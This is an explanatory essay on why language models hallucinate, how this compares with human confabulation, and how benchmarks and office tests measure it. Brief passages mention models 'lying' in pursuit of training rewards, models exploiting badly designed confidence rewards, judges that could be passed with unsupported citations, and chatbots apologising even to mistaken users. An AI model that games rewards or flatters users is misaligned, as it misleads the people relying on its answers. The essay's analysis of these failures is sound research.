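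In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They object that both terms suggest something has gone wrong when a model's output is false, even though the model produces true and false output by the same process. They prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt used for speech that is indifferent to truth. Lying differs because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that a system built to produce convincing text is at least a "soft" bullshitter, meaning one that need not intend to mislead anyone about its aims.

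The argument by Hicks and colleagues that models are indifferent to the truth fits pretraining well, since pretraining penalizes a model only for how badly it predicts the next token. It fits later training less well, because developers now reward correct answers wherever they can check them. Complete indifference is also hard to reconcile with the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which inviting "I don't know" as an answer led to much more expressed doubt. A defender of Hicks could answer that a habit of accuracy learned through rewards still isn't concern for the truth. That may settle the philosophical question, but employers still need to know how reliable the habit is.

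None of the three words is much use for prediction by itself. "Confabulation" rightly suggests plausible detail and no need to deceive, but it misleads readers who then picture an honest colleague with a bad memory.

### Clinical categories applied to models

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper, tries to make the clinical comparison measurable by assigning a number to each of three features of confabulation from Kopelman's 1987 study. Confident delivery is represented by low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. An elaboration ratio represents the amount of story around the answer, and the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence represents failed self-monitoring. A scheme based on these numbers sorted answers into six categories and agreed fairly well with 50 hand-labelled examples (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is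 perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The test used 200 answers that a very small open model gave to trivia questions, with and without written-out reasoning. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. A score that counted only correct answers would improve, but someone who had to rely on the answers might well prefer the version that refused. The result faintly resembles that of Schnider's amnesic patients, in whom a broader search seemed to bring back more true words and more false ones.

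The labels are less reliable. The paper classes 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations because they were confident and elaborate, but every answer was a reply to a direct question, so all of them were provoked in the ordinary sense of the word. Schnider and colleagues had already warned against using "spontaneous" to mean "severe", since the two did not always occur together in their patients. Their criterion for spontaneous confabulation was acting on the false belief, so the nearest counterpart would be an AI agent that invents a supplier's order and then pays for it. The model tested was also far smaller than the ones firms now use, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models do any of this.

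de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, make the comparison in words, with a table that sets human and machine errors side by side. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words during silence, rather as people with hearing loss are more prone to hear voices. For text they prefer "confabulation". Leading questions have a similar effect on both sides. Witnesses "remember" broken glass when the questioner says that two cars smashed into each other, and models are more likely to go wrong when a prompt takes something false for granted, such as a request to explain why vaccines cause autism. But de Boer and colleagues locate the likeness in behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. They also describe human confabulation as gap-filling, the explanation that did badly in Schnider's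 test with Princess Lolita.

In that test, most of the amnesic patients did not try to answer the fake questions. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, three students in Ljubljana (Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar) gave Llama 3.1 8B trick prompts, many containing a false assumption, and judged 359 of its 608 responses to be confabulated. The model is small and old, and the prompts were designed to make it confabulate, so the rate does not show how often models do so in ordinary use. Even so, "filling gaps" may describe models better than it describes patients.

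### Memory, doubt and correction

A person usually remembers something about how she learned a fact. The paralegal who says there is no notice clause can add that she read the contract on Tuesday and looked for one. A model's weights hold the combined effect of an enormous number of texts, with no dependable record of which text supports which statement. If the contract is in the model's input, the model can draw on the wording directly instead of relying on recall, much as a person rereads a page. C could no longer reliably remember his own life, though he kept most of his general knowledge. A model has no personal past to misremember, so its errors are about the world, such as a date, a case name or a clause.

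Healthy people also check a memory before they act on it, through Schnider's early filter, a later check on content, or both. Developers have not built a separate part for this into the basic model. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals of accuracy, and reasoning models can review their own steps. Whether either affects the answer depends on the model's training and instructions, whereas a paralegal rarely needs to be told that she may say she doesn't know.

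Model hallucination and human confabulation are most alike in that both can occur without any sign of doubt, which should make people worry about each other's confident claims too. Confabulating patients normally feel no doubt, a state that *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial, calls the feeling of rightness. The choice-blindness participants sounded just as sure about the faces they had rejected. Hesitation is a useful signal when a speaker suspects he may be wrong, but it is missing when he has no idea that he is. Over a working week, an employer can at least expect some hesitation from a colleague, but may get none from a model.

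Models and people differ more in what happens after a mistake. Schnider's psychiatrist kept looking for the patients she expected, though she never found them. In a simpler task, confabulating patients like her had trouble switching their guess to a second face once the first had stopped being right. But patients in the clinical trial confabulated less after about three weeks of treatment, and were less certain when they did. A healthy colleague needs far less correction than that, and if a client catches her inventing a clause, she will remember it for years.

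A model can use a user's correction for the rest of a conversation, but its weights do not change. The correction does not carry over to the next user unless the software has stored a note or the developer later retrains the model. In a 2025 post on the blog Skywritings about "hallucination" and "confabulation", Stevan Harnad observes that amnesic patients may become angry when confronted with the evidence, whereas developers have trained chatbots to concede at once and apologise. Such an apology is weak evidence that the model was wrong, since a confident but mistaken user may get one too.

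A paralegal who invents clauses risks her job, and the lawyer who signs her work risks his licence. Those stakes make people check the work, though they also tempt people to hide mistakes, and Neisser noticed that Dean's errors tended to enlarge Dean's own part in events. A model has no career to protect, and no reputation with a client that a bad summary would damage. Farquhar and colleagues list "lying" in pursuit of a reward among the causes of false output, so Marcus goes too far when he infers that models do not lie, but that reward belongs to training and not to the model's work for a client.

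The last difference is that everyone who uses a given model uses the same weights, which has no real counterpart in a human workforce. Suppose a firm has 200 contracts that contain the same unusually worded clause. Any reader, human or model, has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the clause, and one who misunderstands it summarises every contract they are given wrongly. If ten paralegals take 20 contracts each and err independently, the firm can expect 20 bad summaries, and the chance that all 200 are bad is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If one model summarises all 200, the expected number of bad summaries is still 20, but the chance that all of them are bad is 10%.

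Real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Ten paralegals with the same supervisor may share a misreading, and copies of a model can give different answers because the software draws tokens at random and the surrounding text varies. Some errors change from one attempt to the next, like the wrong protein variant that a model sometimes named as the target of sotorasib. Others persist, like the trivia errors that a model repeated however the question was worded. Farquhar and colleagues trace some persistent errors to mistakes in the training data, such as common misconceptions. Running the same model again may expose an error that varies, but it will tend to repeat one that persists. A model from another developer may also share a persistent error if both models learned from the same web pages. However, a shared error is easier to trace, because once someone finds it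 in one contract, the firm knows which others to check.

### Judging a model as one judges a colleague

When a junior's summary of a contract is clear and cites clause 14.2 on page seven, a supervisor concludes that the junior read the contract, because faking such a summary would take effort and be easy to expose. This is usually reasonable with people. But a model can produce "clause 14.2" as easily as "a later clause", so its reference shows only that the claim can be checked. Each added detail is also another statement that may be false, so it makes sense to check the cited page.

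Reputation also misleads people about models. A lawyer who can restructure a merger rarely gets the parties' names wrong, so firms check senior lawyers' work less. When a model does the hard part of a task well, that is a weaker sign that it will get the rest right, as Muse Spark's results on the Harvey legal benchmark showed. For someone who needs summaries of cleaning contracts, a model's record on those summaries is a better guide than its record on harder work.

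Asking a model for an explanation helps less than one would hope. The stocking survey gives some reason to doubt a colleague's account of why she included the notice clause, but she can often point to the page she was looking at. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a model asked for an explanation returns a likely one without access to the causes it describes. A supervisor who asks "Why did you include this?" may therefore get a good paragraph about market practice. Asking the model to quote the sentence in the contract gives the supervisor something to look up.

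This comparison may flatter people, who also err often and with confidence. Participants missed 87% of the switched faces, and Dean was wrong about a meeting with the president. A confident false statement is therefore no reason by itself to keep a model out of a job, and whether people or models err more in a given task has to be measured. These human errors are also a reason to trust colleagues somewhat less. If sincere people explain choices they never made in as much detail as choices they did make, a supervisor should also open page seven to check the junior's work.

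Precautions against human confabulation may not work against model hallucination. Offices have long designed their checks around human error. They rely on people who remember being caught, who fear losing their licences, and whose mistakes are partly independent, so a second reader is likely to notice what the first missed. Cross-examination, other witnesses and the White House tapes provided similar checks on John Dean's Watergate testimony. A firm that replaces ten paralegals with one model, and has the same model review the work, loses much of this protection even if the model makes fewer mistakes. However, the firm can give the model the same contract a hundred times and count how often it reports the notice clause, a test that would be impractical with a paralegal.

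## Why models hallucinate and which tasks invite it

An employer can run the same contract through a model a hundred times to measure how often it invents the notice clause, but to predict which other work the model will get wrong, the employer needs to know why it hallucinates. Bad training data is one cause, but a model could still hallucinate if every sentence it learned from were true and current. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for base models, which have only been pretrained.

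### Why prediction leads to guessing

One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. The web is full of such remarks. A model can learn from them that "sandwich" often follows "tuna", but it can't work out from any pattern who ate what on which day. If the model produces such remarks as often as people write them, it has to make most of them up.

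Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala apply a related idea to text generators, which they call calibrated if they generate pieces of information about as often as those pieces occur in natural text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because a mismatch raises its average penalty.

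Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the fullest version of the argument, which they first set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a crude truth test, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. A calibrated model that never erred would do well on this test. So if the training data offer no way to tell true from false, a calibrated model must generate falsehoods. In symbols:

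err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, E is the set of plausible statements that are false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err_iiv is the error rate of the truth test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test statements come from V, as often as they occur in natural text, and half come evenly from E. The test accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|.
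- δ is the calibration gap, the difference between how often the model generates the accepted statements and how often they occur in natural text.

Suppose the only statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people, whom writers mention equally often. V has 1,000 true statements and E has 364,000 false ones, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over the year for the other 200 people. Each birthday it has learned gets a probability of 1/1,000, far above the cut-off of 1/364,000. Each date for the other 200 people gets 1/365,000, just below the cut-off, so the test wrongly rejects their true birthdays. That is a fifth of the true half of the test, and there are no mistakes in the false half, so err_iiv is 0.10. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0:

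err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is very close.

If the model says "I don't know" about those 200 people, it makes no false statements. This is consistent with the formula because δ rises to 0.20: a fifth of the model's output is now a phrase that never occurred in its training text. Pretraining penalises that mismatch, so a base model would not learn to do this by itself.

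### Facts that appear only once

In practice, nobody can list the birthdays missing from the training data, but Kalai and Vempala estimate how often they will come up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one birthday statement at random from the training data, the chance that the remaining data never give that person's birthday is the share of birthday statements whose fact appears exactly once. This share, the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often the next birthday statement will be about someone whose birthday is not in the data.

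If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training statements. With 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them singletons, and a calibrated model, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 0.20, so the true minimum is between about 0.18 and 0.20.

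Singletons only give an estimate of how many facts are missing from the training data. A model may well have memorised a birthday that appeared once, in an obituary, and its guesses are mostly about people whose birthdays never appeared. Models rarely get capital cities wrong. The training data repeat these many times, so the singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not imply any errors.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the correct answers follow no pattern, each has only one wording, the training text contains no errors, and users ask about the same things that the text covers. Relaxing the last two would probably increase hallucination. The original version by Kalai and Vempala did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. As *Innovation* (2026) notes, it also defines truth only by the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating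 if it stated a true fact that is not in Wikipedia.

The theory also leaves some familiar errors unexplained. Authors, libraries and search indexes repeat the titles of published papers many times, so models should seldom invent references, yet they are notorious for it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Poor representation also explains some counting errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one D.

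The theorem also does not cover the invented notice clause. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add to a document it has been given, because checking the output against the document could filter out the additions.

### Why later training can keep the habit

Later training teaches models to admit ignorance some of the time, but it also makes them less well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The tests that developers use to compare models often reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that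 nine used this kind of grading.

The effect shows up in a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy because it got slightly more questions right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on people's preferences can have a similar effect if the reward favours confident, detailed answers.

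This explanation is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different grading rules to measure the effect. They also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so developers can make progress even while accuracy is still usually the main measure reported. Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers.

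### A penalty that sets the required confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

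L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should answer "I don't know". At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading, and at t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. A high threshold would suit a question about a lift's load limit, and a low one would be enough for guessing what an acronym stands for.

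In a test on SimpleQA, each of four leading models from late 2025 answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this safeguard lowered every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every score, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who ranks models by scores that include the penalty therefore has a reason to adopt the safeguard.

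The models were still overconfident when told the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Newer models may do better. The top scorer on Artificial Analysis' recall test, with 79% right and about 12% wrong, would average about 0.43 points per question at a penalty of 3, but about −0.29 at a penalty of 9. This comparison is rough because that test has different questions and did not state these penalties.

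Developers can also train models on such penalties. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can exploit badly designed rewards for confidence, and that accuracy then drops most on harder questions.

### What happens inside a model

Some researchers have looked for the point inside a model at which it guesses instead of saying "I don't know". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They identified features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these strengthen or suppress one another.

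The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. When they had it continue a sentence, as a base model would, it answered pickleball. When they asked in the usual chat format, it replied that it could find no record of him. In that format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered basketball. When they strengthened the known-person features while asking about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

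This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-person features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

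These are hand-picked cases from one model, and the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They also had to push the features much harder than normal to change the answers, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

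Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) later covered more models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, testing ten small open ones on questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer, and questions for which they had removed a supporting document. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the highest score of any token that would begin an answer with the highest score of any token that would begin an admission of ignorance. Which score was higher matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The answer token scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

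Even so, the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a median of about 5% of each model's components. Components in earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and those in later layers reduced it, though often by too little. A small program trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at determining whether to answer or abstain.

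This differs from the finding in Haiku, where the model declined by default and recognition switched that off. The models, questions and methods were all different, so both accounts may be right. In both, a model can answer despite carrying a signal that it should abstain. Other work supports this. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a method by Chen and colleagues that uses a model's internal activity to estimate, before it answers, whether a question lies within its knowledge. Some hallucinations may therefore come from poor use of information the model already has, which more training data alone would not fix.

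### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their proof lists models in order and gives each one a different question. It then defines the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer that model gives, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A refinement of the proof makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

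The proof assumes an unlimited supply of questions, each with exactly one correct output, and a model that learns only from examples of questions and answers. It also relies on correct answers constructed so that the models get them wrong, and nothing suggests that the contents of a cleaning contract are like that. A model can also fail on infinitely many questions without failing often. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, for example, a law office would never notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues make the general point in the title of their 2025 paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

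Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. A program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts even "I don't know" as an error whenever a correct answer exists. But they concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can look things up. Kalai and colleagues assume that "I don't know" is acceptable and that the program can tell which questions it covers.

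The reply is right, but abstaining makes a model less useful. A paralegal's assistant that declines every question makes no false statements, but it also does no work. An employer needs to know how many false statements remain once a model answers enough questions to be useful, and neither side's theorem gives that number for real work.

### Task features that raise the risk

Rare facts are risky because the training data may contain them once or not at all. A travel writer can probably rely on a model for the capital of Peru, but not for the year a village museum there opened. Much of what an office needs, such as who approved an invoice, never appears in public text, so a model without the records can only guess or decline to answer. The Karpathy case suggests that half-familiar subjects need particular care, because recognising a name can stop a model from declining when it lacks the facts.

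Exact identifiers, such as dates, account numbers and case numbers, are hard to guess. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, once in 365 times for a birthday, and once in 100 million times for an eight-digit account number. A vaguer answer, such as "in autumn", might be true, but a test that asks for the date gives it no credit. A model can also substitute one number or name for another, and *HalluSAE* (2026) linked these two kinds of error to different internal features.

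When a request contains a false premise, there may be no true answer of the kind the user wants. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that starts a list of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". Writers rarely start such a list and then admit they don't know the names, so the most likely continuation is a set of invented names. The same can happen when a paralegal asks what notice period a contract sets when it sets none, or when a doctor asks about a test result that isn't in the notes. In Haiku, the "can't answer" features also became active when the response challenged a premise, so a familiar subject might suppress the correction of a false premise too.

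Very long inputs make it harder for a model to use the right passage. Models draw on earlier text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. A 50-token clause is 0.5% of a 10,000-token contract but 0.005% of a million-token case file, where far more text can take weight away from it. A model that misses the clause may instead state what such contracts usually contain. Xu and colleagues list diluted attention among the causes of hallucination that earlier surveys proposed. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for rare facts, and no theorem shows that the error is unavoidable in this case.

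A form that requires an entry can encourage a model to guess, just as an exam does when it gives no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model fills in an insurance claim from a customer's letter, and the software rejects any form without a policy number. If the letter doesn't give one, the model can only complete the form by inventing a number. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a test of whether a model makes up a value that is missing from the document it was given. If the form accepts "not stated", the model at least has a truthful way to complete it.

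## Measuring how often a model hallucinates in the work at hand

Published hallucination rates vary widely, sometimes even within one article. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 3.3% to 7% for simple summaries, about 22% for the best model on difficult open questions, and more than 60% in some clinical and legal studies. None of these figures estimates how often a model will invent a clause when summarising a cleaning contract. The tests differ in how hard the questions are, whether the model has a source to work from, whether it may decline to answer, and what total the errors are divided by.

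Suppose a firm asks a model 1,000 routine questions. The model answers 980 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 10. It gave wrong answers to 1% of all the questions, but to 50% of the 20 it did not answer correctly. Both figures are accurate, and a report could give either one as the model's hallucination rate.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The second kind of rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or reworded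 ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

The developers tried the questions on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The model being tested has no documents, search or other tools, so it has to answer from memory. Its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that a similar invitation to admit ignorance matters.

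A second model then compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers with these four grades, in that order, then:

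accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is a penalty of 1 in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

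A model's accuracy and hallucination rate can add up to more than 100% because their denominators differ. If a model is right on 60% of questions and has a hallucination rate of 70%, readers can tell that the 70% isn't a share of all questions.

The grading rules also affect the rate. One question asks which version of NumPy, a software library, introduced a feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and the grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect, though a programmer would probably find it good enough. But a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, and names two people who might have, is marked "not attempted" and not penalized. A firm might reasonably choose different rules for its own work.

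### Results at launch and now

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% of questions answered correctly and about 31% answered incorrectly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got more questions right (39%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong and scored about −10. Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

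Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points higher than Grok 4's 39%, and its net score implies that it was wrong on about 40% of questions. It led because of its higher accuracy, but when it did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about 85% of the time instead of declining to answer.

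In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its question set. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The new set, version 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it although the models have not changed, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing new scores with old ones. If a buyer compared one model's old score with another model's new score, the gap would partly reflect the change in questions.

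The table gives results on version 1.1. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' current listing, and those for the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some columns were calculated from the published scores. "Neither" covers partly correct answers and questions the model did not attempt.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all not right) | Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) |
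|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

For Fable 5.2, accuracy is 79% and the net score is 67, so it is wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions. It does not answer 21% correctly, and 12/21 is about 57%. The published scores are whole numbers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. For Opus 5.5 the article gives the net score (48) and the hallucination rate (50%) but not the accuracy. The net score equals the share right minus the hallucination rate times the share not right, which gives:

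share right = (0.48 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.50) ≈ 0.65

The last column is probably the most useful for someone who has just received an answer. It leaves out the questions the model declined, so it is roughly the chance that a definite answer is wrong. Across this set of questions, it is about 13% for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Argon. But Argon gives a fully correct answer to fewer than half of the questions, so a researcher who used it would have to look up many more answers elsewhere.

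Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. At a penalty of 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon are almost level, with averages of 0.42 to 0.45 points per question. At a penalty of 9, Fable's average falls below zero, while Carbon averages about 0.2 and Argon about 0.3. These averages assume that the models would answer the same questions if told about the higher penalty, but they might abstain more often.

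The 4.2% in Voss's title appears to be the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, the lowest rate on the current list. The 58% accuracy in the table is from the high setting, so the two figures should not be combined. Voss also writes that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the rate is a share of only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Voss reports that Carbon answers at least 45% of questions correctly, so it hallucinates on at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions. The mistake makes Carbon look worse than it is, and it would make Fable 5.2 look wrong more than half the time.

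### Tests that supply the documents

A model summarising a contract for a paralegal is given the contract, so a recall test is a poor guide to how often it will hallucinate in that task. The low rates for summaries in Voss's article are a better guide. They come from a leaderboard kept by the company Vectara, which in July 2026 listed hallucination rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for a Mistral model and 7% for GPT 5.4. The article doesn't state whether these are percentages of summaries or of sentences. If 3.3% of sentences were false and errors were independent, about half of all twenty-sentence summaries would contain at least one false sentence.

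A test can supply documents without measuring hallucination well. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, models complete 100 tasks about professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. When Artificial Analysis runs it, a judge model checks the answers against 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. The judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. If no criterion rules out an invented notice clause, an answer that includes one can still meet every criterion and pass.

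In AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects with thousands of source files, the judge that applies the checklist doesn't see the files either. It is instructed to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", without confirming what the cited source says. A model could therefore pass a checklist item on citations by citing a specific page that doesn't support its claim.

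MLCR-AA comes closer, with 60 questions about long medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three judge models find that it is complete and that none of its claims contradict the record. This should catch intrinsic hallucinations, such as a wrong date for an operation. It may miss extrinsic ones, such as "the patient has no known allergies" when the record never mentions allergies, because they don't contradict the record. For a contract summary, the best benchmark to copy is the Harvey legal benchmark, which checks each piece of work against its sources and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

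All these tests also stop after one piece of work, while people often ask a chatbot several questions in a row. By the second question, the model's first answer has become part of the text it continues. If its first answer gave the paralegal a right to end the contract on thirty days' notice that the contract doesn't contain, and she asks how to serve that notice, the model is likely to produce a clear procedure for doing so. A test of a chat assistant should therefore use whole conversations. It should also record the first hallucination separately from those that follow from it, because preventing the first might remove the rest.

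### Running a test on local work

Benchmark rankings do not carry over reliably from one kind of work to another. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched, Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in all six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus was first in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An office that summarises cleaning contracts does narrower work than any of these domains, and it can test models on its own contracts.

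The sample should come from real work. The office could number last year's contracts and let a computer pick 300 at random, keeping the poor scans and the ones with handwritten changes. Choosing by hand tends to favor tidy documents, which make the model look more accurate than it is. The test should also use the same model version, instructions, settings and documents as the real work will.

Sometimes a rare type of document deserves a closer look. Suppose 10% of the contracts have handwritten changes. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them, so the office tests 150 of these and 150 ordinary ones. It finds material hallucinations in 15 of the amended contracts (10%) and 2 of the ordinary ones (1.3%). Adding them up gives 17 in 300, or 5.7%, but this overstates the rate because amended contracts make up half the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives:

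0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 2.2%

The separate rates are more useful than the average here because the office may decide to let the model draft summaries of ordinary contracts and have people summarize the amended ones.

The office should write its definition of hallucination before anyone looks at the output, or the graders may adjust it to fit what they find. The half-page for the office move would serve as a template. Graders then apply the definition and count material hallucinations, minor ones and omissions separately.

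Two people who know contracts should grade each summary independently, without being told which model produced it. Mixing in some summaries that paralegals wrote keeps the graders from looking harder at a text because a machine wrote it, and gives the office a human error rate to compare with the model's.

Graders miss errors too, and planting some in copies of the summaries can show roughly how many. If the graders find 16 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about 80%. If they also find 12 real ones, the actual number is probably nearer 12/0.8 = 15. This assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, so the planted ones should look like the mistakes the model really makes, rather than absurd clauses that would be too easy to spot.

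Expert graders are expensive, but a model can do some of the grading. Jackson and colleagues tried several models as graders and chose the one whose grades agreed best with people's. An office can choose a grader the same way, by testing models on 50 or 100 summaries that its experts have already graded. A model may score answers from its own model family too high, so AA-Briefcase splits its grading among models from three developers.

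### Testing again after a change

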